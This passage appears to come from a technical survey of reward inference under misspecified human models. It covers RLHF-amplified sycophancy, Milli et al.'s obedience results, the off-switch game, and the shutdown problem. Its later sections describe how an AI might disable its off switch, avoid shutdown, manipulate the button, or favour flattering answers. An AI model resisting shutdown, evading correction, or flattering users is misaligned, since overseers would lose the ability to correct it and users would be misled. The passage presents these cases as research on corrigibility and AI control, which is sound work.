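A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose the driver with $\beta = 2$ has roads worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and roadworks close the best one. She then takes the second-best road on 86% of trips and the worthless one on 14%. A learner that doesn't know about the closure sees that she never takes the best road and concludes that it is the worst of the three.

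Leaving out a road the advisor could have taken is less serious if she really is a soft maximiser, because the learner can ignore her trips on that road and still compare the others correctly.

Wrongly assuming that a person has an option is most dangerous when that option is a way to object. Suppose a robot is doing something worth either 1 or −1 to a person, and the learner thinks the person can switch it off, for a value of 0. With $\beta = 2$, the learner multiplies the odds that she likes what the robot is doing by 7.4 each time she leaves it running. After three times, the odds have risen about 400-fold, even if she could never reach the switch. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied errors of this kind in 2020, and Skalse and Abate cite their finding that the effect on the inferred rewards can sometimes be catastrophic.

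### Votes that do not fit the formula

When people compare a language model's answers, their votes may not fit any set of Bradley–Terry scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies the case where a user states a false belief and raters compare answers that agree with it to answers that correct it. It shows that when the votes don't fit, the fitted scores can favor one kind of answer even though raters on average prefer the other.

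Four answers are enough for such a reversal. The table gives a constructed example, showing the share of raters who prefer each correction to each agreeing answer. Raters split evenly between the two corrections and between the two agreeing answers.

| | Against agreeing answer A | Against agreeing answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correction 1 | 99% | 30% |
| Correction 2 | 30% | 30% |

The Bradley–Terry model measures strength of preference by log-odds, which are 4.60 for the 99% vote and −0.85 for each of the others. The average is 0.51 in favour of correcting the user. But if all pairs count equally, the best-fitting scores are about 0.30 and −0.42 for the two corrections and −0.30 and 0.42 for the two agreeing answers, so agreeing scores 0.12 higher on average.

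The fit has to match the overall vote shares, and agreeing answers win 53% of these votes. To match the 99% vote as well, the fit would have to score Correction 1 far above A. But raters consider A and B equally good, and most of them prefer B to Correction 1.

If some set of scores fits the votes exactly, no such reversal is possible (Theorem 4). A small misfit can't cause one either if the average preference is strong enough (Theorem 5). For example, if all the real and fitted probabilities for these pairs lie between 10% and 90% and differ by 2 percentage points on average, the fit can't reverse an average preference above 0.22.

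Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. On roughly 30–40% of these prompts, the reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to corrections. This doesn't show how often misfit causes this preference, since the raters may have preferred agreeable answers themselves.

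### When a better model gives better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, look for a similar guarantee for IRL. They ask whether a nearly correct model of a person is enough to infer nearly correct rewards, and start with a case where it isn't. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether she prefers low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). She is a soft maximiser, except that when θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times as likely as the formula implies to pick from one tiny interval.

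Suppose that interval surrounds 0.99, and the learner sees her pick 0.99. The learner infers that θ is close to 1, although θ is close to 0. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the KL divergence between her behaviour and the learner's model is only about 0.01. Theorem 2 generalises this to every decision problem with continuous actions and every dataset.

The construction is artificial, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, because the quirk has to lie exactly where the data are. They require the observed action to be the person's most likely one, but when actions are continuous, this means only that the probability density is highest there. In this example, she picks from the interval less than once in a thousand decisions.

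Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of every action is *strongly concave* in the reward parameters. This means that its graph curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. If θ* is the true parameter and $\tilde\theta$ the one the learner infers, then on average

$$\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and those the model predicts from her true rewards, averaged over the states she visits (Theorem 3).

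With unlimited data, the learner picks $\tilde\theta$ because it predicts the advisor's choices better than $\theta^*$ does, and the curvature means that it does so by at least $\frac{c}{2}\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$. Nothing can predict her choices better than her real probabilities do, and $\theta^*$ falls short of those by only $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, so $\frac{c}{2}\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$ is at most $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$.

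The size of $c$ matters a great deal. When a soft maximiser with $\beta = 1$ chooses between two roads and the unknown parameter is the gap in their values, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the better road. The value of $2/c$ is about 10 if the gap can't exceed 1, but about 300 if the gap can be as large as 5, because a person who almost always chooses the better road reveals little about how much better it is.

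Strong concavity also fails in some ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues give a small grid where moving up is the best first step if a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. A learner that sees the person move up cannot tell from that move which of the two ranges the reward is in.

Experiments tested the relationship on simulated people in three grid worlds, where 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. The people either underestimated this risk or were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the model of the person.

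In the test with human data, 10 people played Lunar Lander and the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the pooled games and treated the network's policy as the true human policy. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this policy with a nearly optimal one. The error in the inferred position fell as the share of the human policy rose, for all three landing pad positions they tried.

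This result is encouraging, but the test was not very hard, because there was only one number to infer and each new model brought the estimate closer to the right answer. Real researchers may correct one bias and leave another that the first had partly cancelled.

### How both results can hold

Skalse and Abate's examples depend on reward functions that produce identical behaviour, but Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single true reward function. In the shop example, the learner can increase the shaping without making its predictions worse. The curvature in that direction is zero, so Theorem 3 doesn't apply.

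Hong and colleagues also limit the size of the rewards. If the person and the learner use discount factors $\gamma^*$ and $\tilde\gamma$, the divergence between their policies is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,\lvert\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*\rvert$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is 3.6, which is too large to be useful. With 0.9 and 0.8999 it is 0.04. The shop example escapes this bound because its rewards grow as the discount factors get closer. A similar bound holds for errors about dynamics.

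The two papers also measure error differently. Suppose one road is better by 0.001 and the learner infers that it is worse by 0.001. Hong and colleagues count this as a success because the squared error is tiny. Skalse and Abate count it as a complete failure because the order is reversed. If nothing else is at stake, the mistake loses the driver only 0.001 per trip. It matters more if the learner repeats it many times or uses the rewards where small differences add up. Hong and colleagues note that some environments greatly amplify small errors in the rewards, so they don't try to bound the learner's performance in new environments.

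### Choosing where to watch

A learner can remove some of the ambiguity by watching the same person in different environments. In the river example, the shaped rewards fit her summer behaviour perfectly. But if they were her real rewards, she would take the river road much more often in winter than she would under the plain rewards. A learner that watches her in both seasons can therefore tell the two sets of rewards apart.

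Villin and colleagues work out which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to get. Their learner first goes through each available environment to get a rough estimate of the rewards. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would most reduce its remaining uncertainty. After the first pass, its worst loss over the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are (Theorem 3.6). The learner may have a further loss in a new environment, caused by features of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations can't reduce it (Theorem 3.7).

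They simulated sets of ten environments that differed from one another to varying degrees, then tested the inferred rewards in 1,000 new ones. The table shows the worst loss after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100:

| How the learner chose environments | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| Most informative, no warm-up | 12.6 |
| Most informative, after a warm-up | 13.6 |
| Each in turn | 19.6 |
| One environment throughout | 24.4 |

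Choosing between the ten environments made no difference when they all revealed the same things. With 100 random mazes, the learner without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100 demonstrations.

That learner often picked mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered around evenly, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another.

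These results don't contradict Theorem 52, because Villin and colleagues assume that reward depends only on the state and the action. Their learner also knows the dynamics of every environment and, in the main results, exactly how the expert chooses. The method therefore solves the transfer problem, but a learner that is wrong about how the person sees the world could still misread her in every environment.

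### Finding out which case applies

Skalse and Abate suggest studying misspecification empirically, since their own results are purely mathematical. As an easy first check, researchers could repeat an inference on existing data with several plausible discount factors and models of the dynamics, and see whether the recommended policy changes. They would also have to compare different reward functions that fit equally well, because an algorithm that always picks the smallest reward function may look stable only for that reason.

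Researchers could run a stronger test by inferring a real person's rewards from her journeys in one city, then predicting her choices after a road closes or in a different city. If the predictions failed, they could fit new rewards to her new choices. If the new rewards fitted well, the original ones had probably failed to transfer. If they also fitted badly, the behavioural model would more likely be wrong.

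Testing Hong and colleagues' optimism requires tasks with known rewards, such as a payment for each outcome. Several teams could independently build models of the participants, so that the models differed in the kinds of errors they made as well as the size. If the models that predicted behaviour better also recovered the payments better, work on human biases would be worthwhile even though no model will be perfect. If some of the best predictors recovered the payments badly, predictive accuracy would be a poor guide to whether a learner had understood what people want.

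## When to follow the person and when to act on inferred values

A learner that has inferred what someone wants will sometimes disagree with her instructions. It will repeat her mistakes if it always obeys, but if it acts on its own inferences, she may be unable to correct it when they are wrong. The learner's assumed β affects this choice because β determines how much her instructions count as evidence about what is good for her.

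### Obeying orders or improving on them

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order from a person at every step and decides whether to follow it. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the action, and only the person, who is a soft maximiser, knows the weights. An obedient robot earns the reward of the actions she orders. Another robot instead uses IRL to infer the weights from her orders, then takes the action that has the highest estimated reward.

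Suppose a passenger tells her car each morning which of two roads to take. One road is always better, by 1 unit of value, but the car starts with no information about which. With β = 1, she orders the better road 73% of the time, so a car that always obeys her takes it on 73% of trips. A car that takes whichever road she has ordered more often has a 95% chance of choosing the better road by the eleventh morning, and in the long run it always does. It then disobeys her only on the 27% of mornings when she orders the worse road.

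Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is right and each decision is separate from the next, a robot that acts on the average of its posterior never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys (Theorem 1), because it departs from an order only when it expects to gain. Such a robot obeys every order if and only if the person never errs (Theorem 3).

The robot can gain more by disobeying a less rational person, but it takes longer to reach that gain. With β = 0.5, the passenger orders the better road on only 62% of mornings. The car eventually gains 0.38 more per trip than it would by obeying, compared with 0.27 when β = 1. But on the eleventh morning it gains only 0.18, compared with 0.22 when β = 1. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features at each step.

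The paper also compares ways of estimating the weights. One robot chooses the weights that make the person's orders most likely, within a generous limit on their size. It obeys her first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best action (Theorem 4). It also takes the same actions whatever value it assumes for β, her degree of rationality, because a wrong β only rescales its estimate (Theorem 5). A Bayesian robot can disobey her first order because its prior can outweigh that order, and its actions can depend on β because β determines how quickly her later orders outweigh the prior.

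### When the model leaves something out

These results assume that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. Suppose the robot is a self-driving car choosing between roads that take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and its model includes only journey time. The 10-minute road is best if she dislikes driving, and the 30-minute road is best if she enjoys it. The 20-minute road is never better than both others, whatever weight the model gives to time. So the car will never take it, even if she orders it to every morning because that road is the only one that avoids a school.

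In the simulations, robots whose models were missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and some earned less than an obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but they still earned more than an obedient robot, and with enough orders they did as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

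### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person, while switching the robot off is worth 0. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

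A soft maximiser lets it go ahead with probability $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-\beta U})$. (Both this paper and Milli and colleagues use β for the inverse of the rationality level, and the numbers here are converted.) Compared with the better of its other two options, the robot's gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

If the person is perfectly rational, the value of waiting for her decision is never negative, since she stops only actions that would be bad for her. If the robot knows $U$ exactly and she sometimes errs, waiting can only do harm.

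For the cases in between, suppose the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any smooth function $f$, a normal variable satisfies $\mathbb{E}[U f(U)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[f(U)] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(U)]$. Putting π in place of $f$ gives

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\beta\,\pi(1-\pi)] \;-\; |\mu|\,P(\text{she overrules the robot's best guess})$$

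The first term is the value of the information in her decision, and the second is what the robot would lose if her interventions were unrelated to $U$.

A simpler rule follows, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't state it. Suppose μ is positive, and take any amount $u$ above zero. She is $e^{\beta u}$ times as likely to stop an action worth $-u$ as one worth $u$. The robot considers a value of $u$ to be $e^{2\mu u/\sigma^2}$ times as likely as $-u$. If her factor is larger, the harm she prevents outweighs the benefit she blocks. The comparison comes out the same way for every $u$, and a similar argument covers a negative μ. Waiting therefore pays exactly when

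$$\beta\sigma^2 > 2|\mu|$$

Take β = 1 and μ = 1, so that acting at once earns 1 on average:

| Robot's standard deviation | Chance that the action is harmful | Chance that she stops it | Value of her information | Cost of being overruled | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 35% | 0.562 | 0.352 | 0.210 |
| 1 | 16% | 30% | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 |

With a standard deviation of 2, $\beta\sigma^2$ is 4, which is above the threshold of 2, so the robot should wait. With a standard deviation of 1, $\beta\sigma^2$ is 1, so the robot should act.

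*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis from normal beliefs to any belief and any pattern of errors. Suppose an action is worth 1 with a probability of 99% and −50 with a probability of 1%, and β is 1. If the robot waits for the person to decide, she almost certainly stops the disaster, which saves 0.50 on average. She also stops the good action 27% of the time, which loses 0.27. Waiting is therefore better than acting immediately by 0.23, even though the robot is 99% sure that its action is good. If the robot puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, waiting is worse by 0.22. Kosoy's learner delegates for a similar reason, to avoid traps.

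Wängberg and colleagues' formula uses only the person's average chance of judging good actions correctly and her average chance of judging bad ones correctly. When the possible values vary in size, it undervalues waiting for a soft maximiser, because she is most reliable when the most is at stake.

### How a machine loses its reason to defer

In the case where waiting gains 0.21, a robot would act at once and lose that gain if it assumed β = 0.4 instead of 1, or if it took its standard deviation to be 1 instead of 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car that would be right not to offer an off switch to its passenger, a toddler on the way to preschool. A machine could mistakenly treat a competent adult like the toddler, and if it had already disabled the switch, she couldn't use it to correct the mistake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the objection that deference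 weakens if the person is irrational or the machine is overconfident.

Whether this conflicts with the earlier advice to guess low when β is unknown, which was meant to avoid overconfidence, depends on where the machine's beliefs about $U$ come from. Suppose it starts with no information about $U$ and learns only from her choices. If it assumes half her real β, the mean and standard deviation it infers are twice as large as they should be. Both sides of the rule $\beta\sigma^2 > 2|\mu|$ then double, so the machine makes the same decision. But if its beliefs come from a prior or another source, a low β gives her veto less weight without increasing the machine's uncertainty about $U$.

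Errors in the machine's model of her values can have the same effect. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes scenarios where such errors remove the machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands. For instance, if a programmer mistakenly gives her real values zero probability, no number of commands can raise it. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions that together guarantee that this kind of machine respects shutdown. One is that the person never asks for shutdown needlessly, which a soft maximiser can't meet because she sometimes stops good actions.

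A machine may not let itself be switched off even when the person it is helping is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that a machine with private information sometimes avoids shutdown in this case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a machine might not value learning, or might doubt that it would learn the person's actual preferences.

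### Keeping the machine uncertain

One reply is to keep the robot from ever becoming too certain of what the person wants. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a version of the game in which the person first compares pairs of options. The robot learns from her answers, recommends a new option, and then decides whether to carry it out, leave things as they are, or let her choose. Her errors are normally distributed, so she is nearly a soft maximiser.

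If a person is fallible, deferring to her is never the best choice for a robot with no uncertainty about her values (Proposition 1). If asking has a downside, such as delay, that robot won't defer even to a perfectly rational person. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which each robot saw 30 noisy comparisons. Robots that kept only a single best estimate of the person's values never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. This matters for reward models that give each answer one score with no margin of error.

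The way researchers collect comparisons can also make a person look less rational than she is. Suppose one road is cheaper and the other quieter, and she can't say which is better overall. If she has to choose, she may weigh the two advantages differently each time. A robot that assumes a single scale of value will treat her changing answers as errors, which gives it less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say they can't compare the options.

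A designer who exaggerates a robot's uncertainty can make it wait when it shouldn't. In the case where waiting loses 0.125, raising the robot's standard deviation from 1 to 2 would have this effect. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, robots performed best when their uncertainty matched the quality of their evidence. Too much uncertainty hurt performance more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

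The robot's justified uncertainty also shrinks as it learns, so the person gradually loses control. This benefits her on average if the robot's model is right, but a robot with a wrong model can become just as certain.

### Making deference a separate requirement

Carey argues for machines that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly, rather than that the whole prior and reward function are right. But a separate requirement to follow shutdown commands is hard to combine with competence. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they lose something by doing so.

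Benavoli and colleagues have the machine rank plans in two stages. It first compares whether plans comply with the person's shutdown instruction, and uses their other merits only to break ties. No amount of useful work can then outweigh the instruction, and her β affects only the second stage. If the machine instead received a bonus of 100 for obeying the shutdown button, it would still do better by ignoring the button when it had 150 unfinished tasks worth 1 each. An infinite bonus would make every obedient plan infinitely good, so the machine couldn't rank a useful plan above a useless one.

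They recommend building this ranking in, because a machine might not learn it reliably from people's comparisons. They leave open how to implement it. They also acknowledge that a machine might accept a worse result now to manipulate the button later.

The proposal assumes that people make no mistakes about shutdown itself, so the car would obey the toddler. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the requirement only in specified circumstances, which could exclude the toddler. It also allows a machine to encourage a shutdown request, since that may be desirable when the machine's actions would lead to catastrophe. But if the machine has to judge whether the specified circumstances apply, it can make mistakes too.

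### Checking the model before relying on it

Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot test its model while it is still obeying. In their simulations, it follows the first ten orders regardless of what it has inferred, and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should almost always find that it would have. If the robot finds too many orders that it would have refused, its model is probably missing something, so it continues to obey.

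When features were missing, this robot earned more than one that trusted its model from the start, and it did just as well when none were missing.

The check would work for the car that considers only journey time, because every order to take the middle road would be evidence against its model. If there were only two roads, of different lengths, any order would fit some weight on time, so the check would not detect a problem. The check can also miss systematic mistakes, such as the satnav driver's, if some set of weights makes the wrong road look best.
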